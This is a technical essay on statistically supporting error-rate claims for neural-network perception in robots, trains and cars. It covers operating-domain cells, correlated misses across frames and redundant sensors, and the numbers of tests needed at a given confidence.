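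People choose the factors that define a cell, so a cell can meet its target and still contain something like the bridge shadow. Wiesbrock states the missing requirement as a "uniformity hypothesis", adapted from ordinary software testing. Software testers subdivide the possible inputs until any two test cases in the same class are equally suitable for revealing a given error. For a machine-learning system, Wiesbrock would subdivide until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same class. He concedes that engineers with realistic resources can hardly define such a subdivision systematically. He advises modeling the ODD as finely as possible, since he considers any approximation better than none.

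The earlier work on micro-ODDs had a different purpose. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* uses Newtonian mechanics to derive rules for how far a car must stay behind the one in front. At 25 metres per second, a car on ice that follows a car on a good surface needs a gap of more than half a kilometre, which nobody would accept on a warm summer day. The paper therefore divides the ODD into cells, calculates the worst case for each, and has the car switch cells as conditions change.

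Since each cell has its own formal proof of safety, the only uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right cell. With a neural network, there is also uncertainty within each cell, because the engineer has only a miss rate and no proof. The paper therefore provides no support for assigning an error probability to each cell.

Its criteria for dividing the ODD are still useful. They allow a cell to be split only if the split permits a substantially shorter gap in a situation that occurs often. The equivalent for a network is a substantially different error rate. Some cells should also assume conditions that stay fairly constant, and separate cells are useful only if the car can observe, or estimate well enough, which one applies. The colour of a pedestrian's coat might predict errors very well, but a train can't use it to decide in advance whether to rely on its detector.

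### Drawing the boundaries

A cell defined by hand can be very narrow, as in Schäfer and Cichon's simulation. Their locomotive travels from one specific track in the Munich North shunting yard to another, in sunshine and clean air, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They divide the route into four cells, starting a new one wherever the track layout gains a feature, such as a branching track. The obstacles are cubes with edges of 0.5 to 3 metres.

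Even with the light, weather, route and task fixed, detection depended strongly on the size of the cube. The locomotive reliably detected cubes with edges up to almost two metres. Above that size detection became intermittent, and the locomotive missed the largest cubes. An average over all sizes would have hidden this pattern. A neural network can have a similar threshold, and fixing the surroundings would not remove it.

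Schäfer and Cichon found the threshold because they increased the cube size in half-metre steps. That design also makes their results unsuitable for estimating a failure probability. If they had continued to four-metre cubes, a larger share of the runs would probably have failed with the same locomotive. A systematic grid is good for finding factors that matter, but an engineer who wants to estimate a rate must either test each kind of demand as often as it occurs in service or correct for the difference.

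Engineers can also derive the boundary from recorded data. The method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, takes each recorded operating state as an anchor point in a space of measured parameters. Around each anchor i it places a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at the anchor and approaches 0 far away. It then combines these functions into a single degree of membership:

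α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A state x with a value of 0.6 from one anchor, 0.5 from another and almost nothing from the rest has α(x) ≈ 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold using held-out data and a stated limit on how many valid states the boundary may wrongly exclude. If the engineers know of states outside the ODD, the method shrinks the bell-shaped functions that extend too far until all of those states lie clearly outside.

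This improves on drawing boundaries by hand, because the data can include combinations of parameters that no expert would have listed. But the resulting region only shows where the system has operated, and the error rate may vary within it. If the recordings include many bridges in deep shadow, those states lie well inside the boundary, whatever the error rate there. The method counts how often the system visited each state, as evidence of coverage, but these counts don't affect the shape of the region. An engineer would have to get the error rates, and the frequencies needed to weight them, from other data.

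### Looking for hidden structure

Whatever method produced the boundary, someone has to check whether the cell is homogeneous. Suppose the network missed 20 of 10,000 test demands in dry daylight. If the engineers have labelled each demand with further details, they can compare the miss rates of subgroups. If the network missed 15 of the 100 demands in deep shadow, where a homogeneous cell would have about 0.2 expected misses, the difference is large enough to see without a statistical test.

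Subgroup comparison can only find factors that somebody thought to label. Comparing morning with afternoon might show ten misses in each half and not reveal the effect of the shadows. But if the engineers label and test 100 irrelevant features, each at the usual 5% significance level, they should expect about five to look important by chance. They therefore need to confirm any suspicious subgroup on new demands.

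Low performance along one feature may also come from several interacting features, such as location, contrast and occlusion, as Gannamaneni points out in *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks*. In the train example, bridges might seem to be the problem when the real cause is low contrast. If the operator then excludes bridges from the condition, the network will still miss people in the shade of trees. According to the final report by Weiß, Drabek and colleagues, *safe.trAIn*, Fraunhofer's part of the safe.trAIn project included a method for detecting systematic weaknesses of this kind, called Semantic Performance Discrepancy.

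Engineers can train a second model to predict the first model's errors instead of checking one feature at a time. The second model uses the labels, the sensor readings or the pictures themselves to estimate the probability that the first model is wrong. The engineers then apply it to demands that neither model has seen and rank them by predicted risk. In a homogeneous cell, the riskiest 1% of demands would contain about 1% of all errors, but if the second model had learned to recognize deep shadow, that 1% would contain three quarters of them.

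Such a result contradicts the claim of homogeneity, but it is also useful. If the second model uses information that the train has in time, it can warn the train not to rely on the detector, and the engineers can redraw the operating condition to exclude the risky demands. If it uses information that the train never has, such as the maintenance crews' rota, the engineers can't exclude those demands this way. They must instead make sure that the rota doesn't change, or allow for the worst rota they consider plausible.

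The main difficulty is that twenty misses in 10,000 demands are very few to learn from, especially if the engineers set half of them aside for checking. They also need to choose their measure of success carefully. A common measure, the share of the variance in the outcomes that a model explains, can be low when errors are rare, even if the condition is far from homogeneous. In the original mix of dry daylight and rainy nights, knowing the condition explains less than 6% of the variance, even though the miss rates differ by a factor of 40. The error rate among the demands that the second model classifies as risky is a better measure.

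Engineers can sometimes detect a hidden factor without being able to name it. If they group the demands into batches, for example by site, a factor that is more common at some sites will make the numbers of misses vary more than chance alone would. Let each batch contain n demands, let p be the average miss rate, and let V be the variance of the true miss rate from batch to batch. If the demands within a batch are independent, the number of misses K in a batch has the variance

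Var(K) = n p (1 − p) + n (n − 1) V

The first term is the variation that chance produces when every batch has the same rate. The second term is the excess, which is zero if the rates don't differ.

Suppose the team tests the network at 50 sites, with 1,000 demands at each. If the miss rate is 0.2% everywhere, the sites average 2 misses each, with a variance of about 2. Now suppose one site in ten has many bridges, which put 10% of its demands in deep shadow, and the other sites have none. Overall, 1% of demands are still in shadow and the miss rate is still 0.2%. But the sites with bridges have about 15 misses each, while most of the others have none or one, so the variance rises to about 22. With 50 sites, chance alone would make the measured variance exceed the average by more than about 35% only one time in twenty, so the team would have no doubt that the sites differed.

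This test cannot detect a hidden factor that is spread evenly across the sites. If 1% of the demands at every site are in deep shadow, all the sites have the same miss rate and there is no excess variance, even though the network misses 15% of the people in shadow. To detect this, the engineers would have to group the demands differently, for example by brightness. When excess variance does appear, it doesn't prove that the sites differ, because errors that cluster in time can also produce it.

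### What a negative result proves

If these searches find nothing, the engineer can claim that no recorded factor separated demands with clearly different error rates in the available data. That is weaker than claiming that the cell is homogeneous, partly because the decisive factor may not have been recorded. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the relevant properties of the world, and their argument applies to the labels on test data as much as to the definition of an ODD.

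The engineers may also have too little data to detect the effect of a factor they recorded. If the network misses nobody in a subgroup of 100 demands, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate there is below about 3%, which is fifteen times the 0.2% they claim for the whole cell. For a subgroup of ten demands the limit is about 26%, so even a miss rate as high as the one in the bridge shadows could go unnoticed. The bridge example shows that such a small subgroup can cause most of the errors.

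A negative result also applies only to the tested version of the network, so the engineers have to repeat the search after retraining, even if the new version has a lower overall miss rate.

The limits of the search can still be useful for working out how much margin the claim needs. Suppose the engineers can't exclude a subgroup that makes up 1% of demands and in which the network misses 3% of people. If the overall rate is 0.2%, the rate for everyone else is about 0.17%. If the subgroup's share triples to 3%, the formula for a change of mix gives an increase of 0.02 × 2.83 percentage points, or about 0.06 points. The team could therefore claim 0.26% instead of 0.2%, and the claim would still hold after such a change.

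This calculation requires a judgement about how large the undetected subgroup is and how much its share might grow. Knowledge of the place can supply the part of that judgement that test results can't. In a factory bay with fixed lamps and trained staff, the proportions probably won't change much. On a public road, nobody can rule out a rare kind of demand becoming ten times as common.

### How narrow is too narrow?

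Even if narrower cells are more homogeneous, they can be too narrow for the aleatoric treatment, which needs the demands within a cell to differ in ways that nobody can predict. A cell containing a single input is perfectly homogeneous, but its error probability is 0 or 1, so there is no chance left to model.

In practice the data run out long before that point. Ten factors with three levels each produce 59,049 cells. A team with 100,000 test demands would have fewer than two per cell on average, and none for many of the rare cells. Wiesbrock's advice to model as finely as possible works for estimating the overall rate, because the rare cells have little weight in the total. But it doesn't give the team a usable error rate for each cell, which a train needs to rely on the detector in only some cells.

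Narrow cells also limit what the system can do. A detector approved only for dry daylight between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. is of little use to a railway that runs trains at 6 a.m. A system with many small cells also crosses boundaries more often, so it has more chances to misidentify the cell it is in. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* suggests making cells of unequal size. Engineers would use small cells for narrow situations that occur often, such as driving at 54 to 56 miles per hour on a flat, dry, divided highway, and larger cells for unusual situations, in which the car would drive cautiously. A similar compromise for error rates would be to split common conditions wherever tests show materially different rates, and to exclude rare conditions or assume a pessimistic rate for them.

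Cells that engineers define after seeing the errors need particular caution. Suppose a network misses 0.2% of people at random, regardless of conditions, and a team records 20 misses in 10,000 demands. The team divides the demands into 100 cells of equal size using time, place and weather. By chance, about 82 of the cells will contain no misses. If the team restricts the operating condition to those 82 cells, it can report 8,200 demands with no misses. The usual calculation would give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.04%. But the true rate in the selected cells is still 0.2%, and another 8,200 demands there would produce about 16 misses.

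The calculation goes wrong because the team used the same errors to choose the boundary and to measure the rate inside it. An engineer can make the same mistake without intending to deceive, by excluding one difficult condition after another with a plausible reason each time. The second model described above carries the same risk, since it can find a complicated combination of factors that happens to fit twenty misses and nothing else.

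Engineers should still learn from errors. The engineer discovered the bridge shadows by studying the misses, and excluding deep shadow would make the train safer. But engineers should use one set of demands to draw the boundary, then fix the boundary and measure the error rate on a new set. If the shadows were the cause, the network will miss about 0.05% of people in the new tests. If the exclusion only fitted chance patterns in the old data, the rate will be back near 0.2%.

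## Are successive errors independent?

Suppose tests have shown that the network in the robot cell misses a person on 1% of camera frames. The camera takes ten frames a second, and a worker needs half a second to get from the edge of the zone to the arm, so the camera takes five frames in that time. The arm stops as soon as the network detects the worker in any frame, so it can hit the worker only if the network misses all five. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion.

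This calculation is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss on one frame does not change the probability of a miss on the next. But the five frames show the same worker in the same coat, in nearly the same posture, in front of the same pallet. Whatever caused the first miss is probably still there a tenth of a second later.

Suppose the network still misses 1% of frames, but a tenth of those misses come from people it misses on every frame, perhaps because their coats match the floor. If everyone is in view for equally long, these people make up 0.1% of those who enter. The probability that the network misses a random entrant five times in a row is then about 1 in 1,000, which is ten million times the 1 in 10 billion obtained by multiplying the five single-frame error rates.

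The general rule follows from letting q be the miss rate for one particular person and p the average of q over everyone who enters. If a person's frames are independent once q is fixed, then

P(k misses in a row) = average of qᵏ ≥ pᵏ

For k of at least two, the two sides are equal only if q is the same for everyone. But q can vary even in a condition where every search for hidden structure finds nothing, because nobody may be able to tell in advance who has a high q.

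Measuring the correlation between frames does not solve the problem either, because the same correlation can occur with different probabilities of repeated misses. In the example, the correlation between two frames of the same person is only about 0.1, where 0 means no association and 1 means the frames always agree. Suppose instead that the network has a 50% chance of missing 0.4% of people in each frame, independently for each person and frame, and misses everyone else just often enough to keep the average at 1%. The correlation is again about 0.1, but the probability of five misses in a row is about 1 in 8,000.

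### The encounter as the demand

The usual solution is to treat the whole encounter as one demand. Each entry is then a single trial, and the engineer estimates how often the arm fails to stop in time. The engineer doesn't have to model the dependence between frames, because the result of each trial already includes its effect. A single frame is a suitable demand only when each frame shows something new, as when an inspection camera takes one picture of each bottle on a conveyor.

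The engineer then has to define a failed encounter. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, notes that hazards are defined over sequences of misperceptions, while the detector works on single frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a stopped car ahead. A tracker, a program that remembers objects from earlier frames, loses a detected car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 1% of frames independently, the probability of missing every frame in a given run of 14 would be 10⁻²⁸, which is too small for any test to check.

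A single missed frame may not matter. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) therefore recommends that test engineers define whether a missed frame in the middle of a track counts as an error. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

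### Persistent misses and flicker

How strongly errors in successive frames depend on one another varies with their cause. *The missing link* compares two reasons why a detector might report the wrong position for an oncoming car. If rain interferes with the sensor, the errors can be treated as independent, given that it is raining. If the car's reflective surface causes them, they can't, because the surface is the same in every frame.

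*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) models such dependence with a hidden state. An object is either detectable or not, and it switches between these states with fixed probabilities from one frame to the next. In an example from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector loses a vehicle for three time steps and then finds it again.

In this model, misses can come in bursts even if everyone has the same long-run miss rate. Suppose the network misses 1% of frames, in bursts that last ten frames on average, so that after a miss the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.9. The probability that five given consecutive frames are all misses is then 0.01 × 0.9⁴, or about 1 in 150.

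Real detectors also flicker. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that they often fail to detect an object consistently in successive frames, even when there is little motion. Abrecht and colleagues list this instability as a safety concern, partly because it makes tracking harder. Flicker helps a robot that stops at the first detection, however, because it ends some runs of misses early. But a detector that flickers in some encounters may still miss an object persistently in others.

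### How much information do the frames contain?

Dependence also reduces what engineers can learn from a test. Suppose a team records 300 encounters of 30 frames each, or 9,000 frames in total. The effective sample size is the number of independent frames that would estimate the miss rate equally precisely:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each encounter, and ρ is the correlation between any two frames of the same encounter. If all frames were independent, the variance of the measured miss rate would be p(1 − p)/n. Each frame is correlated with the m − 1 others in its encounter, which multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This has the same effect as dividing the sample size by that factor.

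With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 1 + 29 × 0.8 = 24.2, so the 9,000 frames carry as much information as about 372 independent ones. The standard error of the miss rate is therefore about five times what it would be if the frames were independent. A faster camera that recorded 60 frames per encounter would give the team 18,000 frames but increase the effective sample only to about 373. Recording another 300 encounters at the original frame rate would double the effective sample to about 744.

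The formula assumes that every pair of frames in an encounter is equally correlated. If misses come in short bursts, frames far apart are less correlated and the effective sample is larger than 372. That figure also applies only to the miss rate per frame. To estimate the share of encounters in which the arm fails to stop, the team has at most 300 trials.

For *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated 500 approaches to a stationary car, which produced 181,000 frames, or about 360 per approach. To estimate how often a detector finds the car at each distance, they grouped the frames by distance and calculated a confidence interval for each group, treating every frame as an independent trial. A group five metres wide contains roughly nine frames from each approach. If the results from frames in the same approach had a correlation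 of 0.8, the interval would need to be more than two and a half times as wide.

They estimated the crash rate by counting runs instead. The car crashed in 330 of another 500 simulated runs, which gives a 95% interval of 62% to 70%. Their predictions from the frame data contained this whole interval at every group width they tried. But they had also widened the detection intervals to allow for changes in the detection rate within each group, and this extra margin may also have covered some of the dependence between successive errors.

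### Dependence between encounters

Encounters can also depend on one another. All the approaches in that study were to the same red Toyota Prius, so they provide a lot of evidence about how well the detector finds this car in the simulator, but much less about how well it finds cars in general.

In the robot cell, the 300 recorded entries might come from only 15 workers who entered 20 times each. A worker's height and gait, and often his coat, are the same at each entry. If the correlation between two entries by the same worker is 0.3, the same formula gives 300 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 45 independent entries. The test for excess variance between batches can detect this dependence if each worker's entries form a batch.

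In service, dependence between encounters is less harmful than dependence between frames. If the mix of workers stays the same, dependence between encounters does not change the expected number of missed entries per year, but it makes them cluster, for instance on days when a particular worker is on shift.

Similarity between successive images can also make a test misleadingly easy. Abrecht and colleagues warn that almost identical images from one sequence can end up in both the training set and the test set, which makes the measured performance unreliable. Engineers can avoid this by assigning whole encounters or places to one set. Abrecht and colleagues mention that Cityscapes, a data set of street scenes, assigns each city to a single set.

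### Two detectors with a shared weakness

Engineers also multiply probabilities when they combine redundant channels, such as two detectors with separate cameras. If each detector misses 1% of people and the misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01% of encounters. But suppose a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause that always makes both miss. Both then miss in 0.1% of encounters because of the shared cause, and in about 0.9% × 0.9%, or 0.008%, by coincidence. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

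Engineers call it a common-cause failure when detectors fail for the same reason. Adding a third detector with the same weakness would reduce the joint miss rate only to about 0.1%. The estimate that the robot cell's camera and its backup laser scanner would both miss someone only once in a million hours also depended on their errors being independent. If half of the scanner's misses are people crouching behind a pallet, whom the camera also misses, both miss someone about once in 20,000 hours.

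*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) suggests supporting the assumption of independence with different types of sensors whose models learn from independent data sets. Where engineers can identify a common cause, it recommends modelling the dependence explicitly. For a set of conditions c, in each of which the two channels fail independently, this gives

P(both miss) = Σ P(c) · r₁(c) · r₂(c)

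where r₁(c) and r₂(c) are the channels' miss rates in condition c.

The formula shows how much narrowing the operating condition helps. If two train detectors both have the earlier miss rates of 0.2% in dry daylight and 8% on rainy nights, with the same mix of demands, multiplying their overall rates of 0.98% gives a joint miss rate of about 0.01%. The formula gives 0.064%, because rainy nights raise both detectors' miss rates at once.

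Restricting both detectors to dry daylight removes this common cause, and multiplying their rates now gives 0.0004%. But suppose 1% of the people stand in bridge shadows, where each detector misses 15% of them. The joint miss rate is then about 0.023%, which is lower than before but 56 times the product. A hidden subgroup can therefore account for most of the joint rate even when it is too small to affect the overall rate much.

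Using different types of sensors does not remove every shared cause of error. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers it reasonable to assume independence for isolated environmental conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. The assumption fails when software freezes or delays sensor data before the system combines it, or when an outside disturbance acts together with sensor wear.

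Dependence between errors can make a system safer or less safe. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two steps of a software agent each fail 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, at least one step would fail in 9.75% of runs and both would fail in 0.25%. With the correlation measured in the paper, the figures are 8.33% and 1.67%. The correlation helps if a single failure ruins the run, but hurts if the second step is meant to back up the first.

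### How often do real detectors fail together?

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on camera images and another on lidar data, which are distances measured with laser pulses. They recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes, a public driving data set. The rates below are calculated from their counts, and the last column is the product of the two detectors' individual miss rates.

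| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| Pedestrians, all distances | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |

At every distance, both detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent. Distance is one common cause, but it isn't the only one, because the excess remains within each distance band. Some of the other causes can be identified; for example, when a pedestrian is far away and returns few laser points, both detectors miss 82% of the time.

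The ratio in the nearest band is only 1.8 to 1, but it would probably be larger for better detectors. The correlation between the misses in that band is about 0.16. If two detectors that each miss 1% of objects had the same correlation, they would both miss about 0.17% of objects, which is 17 times the product of their miss rates. The correlation might not stay the same for better detectors, however. Cao and colleagues also count objects in single frames rather than encounters, and a box in the wrong place can count as a miss.

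The errors are also far from fully dependent. *Failing to Learn* reports that detectors often find an object in only one of the two images from a stereo camera, even though the images look almost the same. A second camera can therefore help, but the size of the benefit has to be measured.

In some tasks, wrongly assuming that errors are independent does little harm. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tests a method that returns a set of possible states of the world, intended to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Although the method treated correlated errors as independent, the true probability that the set contained the true state stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the calculated one. The main drawback was that the sets became up to 4.6 times as large as necessary. An error of four points may be tolerable in a claim of 90%,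 but it would make a claimed joint miss rate of 0.01% meaningless.

### A test of independence for train detectors

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) proposes a statistical test to justify multiplying the miss rates of two channels. The system detects obstacles ahead of driverless freight trains. Each module has one channel that uses a neural network and one that uses conventional image processing. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, so unless the hardware or the voter fails, the module misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it.

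Gleirscher and colleagues first try to exclude other common causes. The channels have separate cameras, processors, power supplies and wiring. Bad weather could corrupt both cameras' images, but Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect this, because fog produces images without discernible shapes and a snowstorm produces white noise. The train would then make an emergency stop. The only remaining common cause they identify is that the channels might evaluate images "in a similar way".

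To test for this, engineers run both channels on the same images in the same order. For each image, an algorithm marks the pixels essential to each channel's result. A chi-squared test, a standard test for an association between two variables, then compares the two series of marked pixels. If the test shows a dependence, the engineers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the misses are independent and multiply the rates. If each channel misses 4%, the module misses 0.16%, and they use this figure to derive the hazard rate for the whole system.

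The test has the advantage of using every image, including those both channels get right. It can show that the channels usually rely on the same parts of the picture, which would be a good reason to redesign one of them. But it compares the pixels the channels use, while the claim is about their errors. One channel might rely on a person's legs and the other on the head, and both might still miss someone in a dark coat at dusk because the whole figure has too little contrast.

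The test could also reject two good channels. Both should rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their marked pixels will tend to overlap even if the channels never miss the same obstacle.

The test may fail to find dependence only because it included too few images. The marked pixels can also form far more patterns than any test has images, so engineers would first have to sort the patterns into a few categories. Gleirscher and colleagues do not specify how, and they report no results from applying the test to real channels. Their argument about weather covers only conditions severe enough for a sensor to recognize. Light fog could reduce the contrast in both cameras' images without triggering an alarm.

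The complete system combines three such modules, and their miss probabilities are again multiplied, on the assumption that different training and software make the modules independent. The system overlooks an obstacle only if all six channels do, which at 4% each would happen about four times in a billion. If just one obstacle in 10,000 were of a kind that all six channels miss, the true probability would be more than 20,000 times as high. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) extends this work and still requires independent channels. It also suggests applying the approach to mixtures of technologies such as radar, lidar and infrared, which should at least share fewer weaknesses.

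Counting joint misses would be a more direct test. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles, 10,000 separate encounters should produce about 16 joint misses under independence, but about 53 if a tenth of each channel's misses share a cause. Engineers could easily see this difference. If each channel misses only 0.1%, the expected numbers would be 0.01 and 1, so engineers would need many more encounters to distinguish the two cases. Without such evidence, they can still claim that joint misses are no more frequent than the better channel's misses.

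## How many tests does a claimed error rate need?

Suppose the factory wants to claim that the network in the robot cell misses at most 1% of the people who enter. The engineers record a number of entries, counting each whole entry as one demand, and the network misses nobody. This result supports the claim more strongly the less likely it would be for a network that misses more than 1% of people.

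A network with a miss rate of p detects one person with probability 1 − p. If the demands are independent, it detects n people in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers choose a confidence level C and require that this probability be no more than 1 − C:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and therefore n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a rate of 1% and a confidence of 95%, the formula gives 298.1, so the engineers need 299 entries without a miss. For a rate of 0.01%, they need 29,956. When the rate p is small, 3/p is a good approximation.

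The 95% describes the test procedure. Of all networks that miss exactly 1% of people, about one in twenty would pass by luck.

### When the network misses someone

With k misses in n demands, the upper bound is the value of p at which a network would produce k misses or fewer with a probability of only 1 − C:

Σ (n choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − C, summed over i from 0 to k

With k = 0, this is the zero-failure rule again. The train network that missed 20 people in 10,000 dry-daylight demands has a measured rate of 0.2% and an upper bound of about 0.29%. Each miss raises the number of demands that a claim of 1% needs:

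| Misses | Demands needed at 95% confidence | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.48% |

The engineers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 299 demands, see one miss and then continue to 473, a network with a rate of exactly 1% has two chances to pass and would do so about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The zero-failure test is the shortest, but it also rejects many good networks. A network that misses 0.5% of people, half the permitted rate, gets through 299 demands without a miss only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock gives a formula that limits both kinds of mistake, for a network expected to have half the permitted rate p₀:

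n ≥ (z₁ √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p is the expected rate, z₁ depends on the accepted risk of rejecting a good network, and z₂ on the accepted risk of passing a bad one. If both risks are 5%, z₁ and z₂ are 1.645, and a limit of 1% requires about 3,130 demands, ten times as many as the zero-failure test. Wiesbrock also gives a simpler formula based on the measured rate, but it shouldn't be used for a network that has missed nobody, because it would then require zero tests.

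Measuring a rate precisely takes even more tests. *The P-DESTRE* (2020), which describes a data set for recognizing pedestrians from the air, cites a rule of about 100/p trials. For a rate of 1% that is 10,000 trials, enough for 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds the measured one by no more than a fifth of its value. Peleska and colleagues want to measure the miss rate of a train's obstacle detector, which they expect to be about 4%, to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. They calculate that this takes 367,702 images. About 3,800 would be enough for a margin of one percentage point.

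Very low error rates are impractical to demonstrate by direct testing. Gleirscher and colleagues consider 10⁻⁷ per hour a tolerable rate for overlooking an obstacle in front of a freight train. Demonstrating that rate directly at 95% confidence would require a single train to run for about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, without overlooking an obstacle. Multiplying the miss rates of independent channels makes a much shorter test possible.

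### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only sampling error, the chance that the recorded demands happened to be easier than usual. It doesn't cover an unrepresentative test, a wrong label or a change in the factory after the test. Testing on a hundred times as many demands would tighten the bound but wouldn't fix any of these problems.

The bound also assumes a single attempt, but Kaindl and Kramer would retrain and test again whenever the bound is too high. If retraining never gets the true rate below 1%, a team using the zero-failure test this way has up to a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A team that plans for up to ten attempts can keep the overall risk at 5% by testing at 99.5% confidence each time, which takes 528 new demands per attempt.

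### The cost of many cells

If engineers divide an ODD into 500 cells and claim an error rate of at most 1% in each, they need 299 demands in each cell, or 149,500 in total. If they instead drew 149,500 demands from the whole operation and the system passed them all without a miss, the result would support an overall rate of 0.002%. Most of the demands are therefore needed because each cell has a separate claim.

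Even 149,500 demands are too few to claim that all the cells meet the limit. If every cell had a true rate of 1%, about 25 of the 500 would pass by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the accepted 5% risk by the number of claims, which leaves 0.01% for each. Every cell then needs 917 demands without a miss, for a total of 458,500. To have a 90% chance of passing all these tests, a network could miss no more than about one person in 4.4 million. Engineers with so many cells have to allow some misses, which increases the number of demands again.

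They can reduce the effort by sharing data between cells, but each way of doing so adds an assumption.

- **Pooling similar cells.** Ten cells with 30 demands each give 300 demands, enough for a joint claim of 1%. To apply that claim to each cell, the engineers must assume that all ten have the same rate. A cell's own 30 demands show only that its rate is below 9.5%, and a cell with a rate of 5% would pass them without a miss 21% of the time.
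- **Testing the hardest cell.** If a network detects people at 80 metres, it presumably detects them at 40. This assumes that engineers know which cell is hardest, which can go wrong. Schäfer and Cichon's locomotive missed the largest cubes, not the smallest.
- **Borrowing from the average.** A statistical model can treat the cells' rates as draws from a common distribution and move each estimate towards the average. It assumes that no cell is exceptional. Suppose the average is 0.5% and the model gives it the weight of 400 demands. A cell with 3 misses in 30 demands then gets an estimate of (2 + 3)/(400 + 30), or 1.2%, although the network missed 10% of the people there.
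- **Claiming only the total.** Engineers can weight each cell's result by its frequency of use and make one claim for the whole ODD. They must then know the frequencies and assume that these will not change.

The last option is unsuitable when the rate matters in every part. Wiesbrock gives the example of a detector that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average rate is about at the limit, although the detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore requires a separate test for each group, with all other circumstances sampled as often as they occur for that group. The same reasoning applies to a micro-ODD if the system will rely on the network in that cell alone.

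### Drawing demands as operation draws them

The formulas assume that each test demand is as likely to produce a miss as a demand in service. This holds if the engineers draw test demands from the operational profile. If they record 299 entries in a week when nobody restocks the pallets, their bound of 1% applies to such weeks. It is little evidence about the miss rate on the night shift, when one entry in twenty involves a crouch.

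In the robot cell, the engineers could record entries at random times over several months. They would have to keep every recording, even the unclear ones, because a blurred picture that an annotator would like to discard may be the kind that the network gets wrong.

Existing data sets rarely follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues point out that developers normally balance training data across categories so that the model performs well in each. They suggest weighting the data or adding generated examples to match the profile. They also note that estimating the profile needs no manual labelling. A factory can therefore estimate how often each kind of entry occurs from many unlabelled recordings, and label only a smaller set to measure how often the network misses.

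Engineers can also re-weight existing tests, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. This works only if every relevant class of situations has some tests. The engineers also have to recalculate the confidence level.

Suppose a team has tested the train network on 100 demands in dry daylight and 900 on rainy nights, but 90% of real demands occur in dry daylight. When the team weights its results to match real demands, each daylight miss adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimated rate, while each rainy-night miss adds 0.011. One daylight miss therefore counts as much as 81 rainy-night misses, and the estimate depends mainly on 100 of the 1,000 tests.

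The overall error rate also depends on the weights given to the two conditions, and more tests within those conditions would not reveal errors in the weights.

### Simulated and staged demands

People rarely stand on a railway line in front of a test train, so engineers stage encounters with actors or dummies, or simulate them. The engineers then know the correct answer for each encounter. But they also choose the postures, clothes and positions, so they need another source for how often each occurs in real operation.

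Simulation makes large numbers of demands affordable, but a test in simulation only bounds the miss rate in simulation. Let s be that rate, and let d be the share of real demands that the network misses in reality but detects in a simulated copy. The real miss rate r then satisfies

r ≤ s + d

To show that d is at most 0.1%, engineers need 2,995 real demands, each paired with a simulated copy, and must find no case of this kind among them. A direct zero-failure test of a 0.1% miss rate needs the same number of real demands. Simulation therefore saves real tests only if engineers assume that the agreement they found in some cells also holds in cells where they have no real data.

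Dong and colleagues, who tested an underwater vehicle in a simulated water tank, consider simulation arguably necessary, but they require that its fidelity be justifiable, that it cover enough scenarios, and that some real tests validate it. Judging by the inequality, a low claimed error rate may require thousands of real tests.

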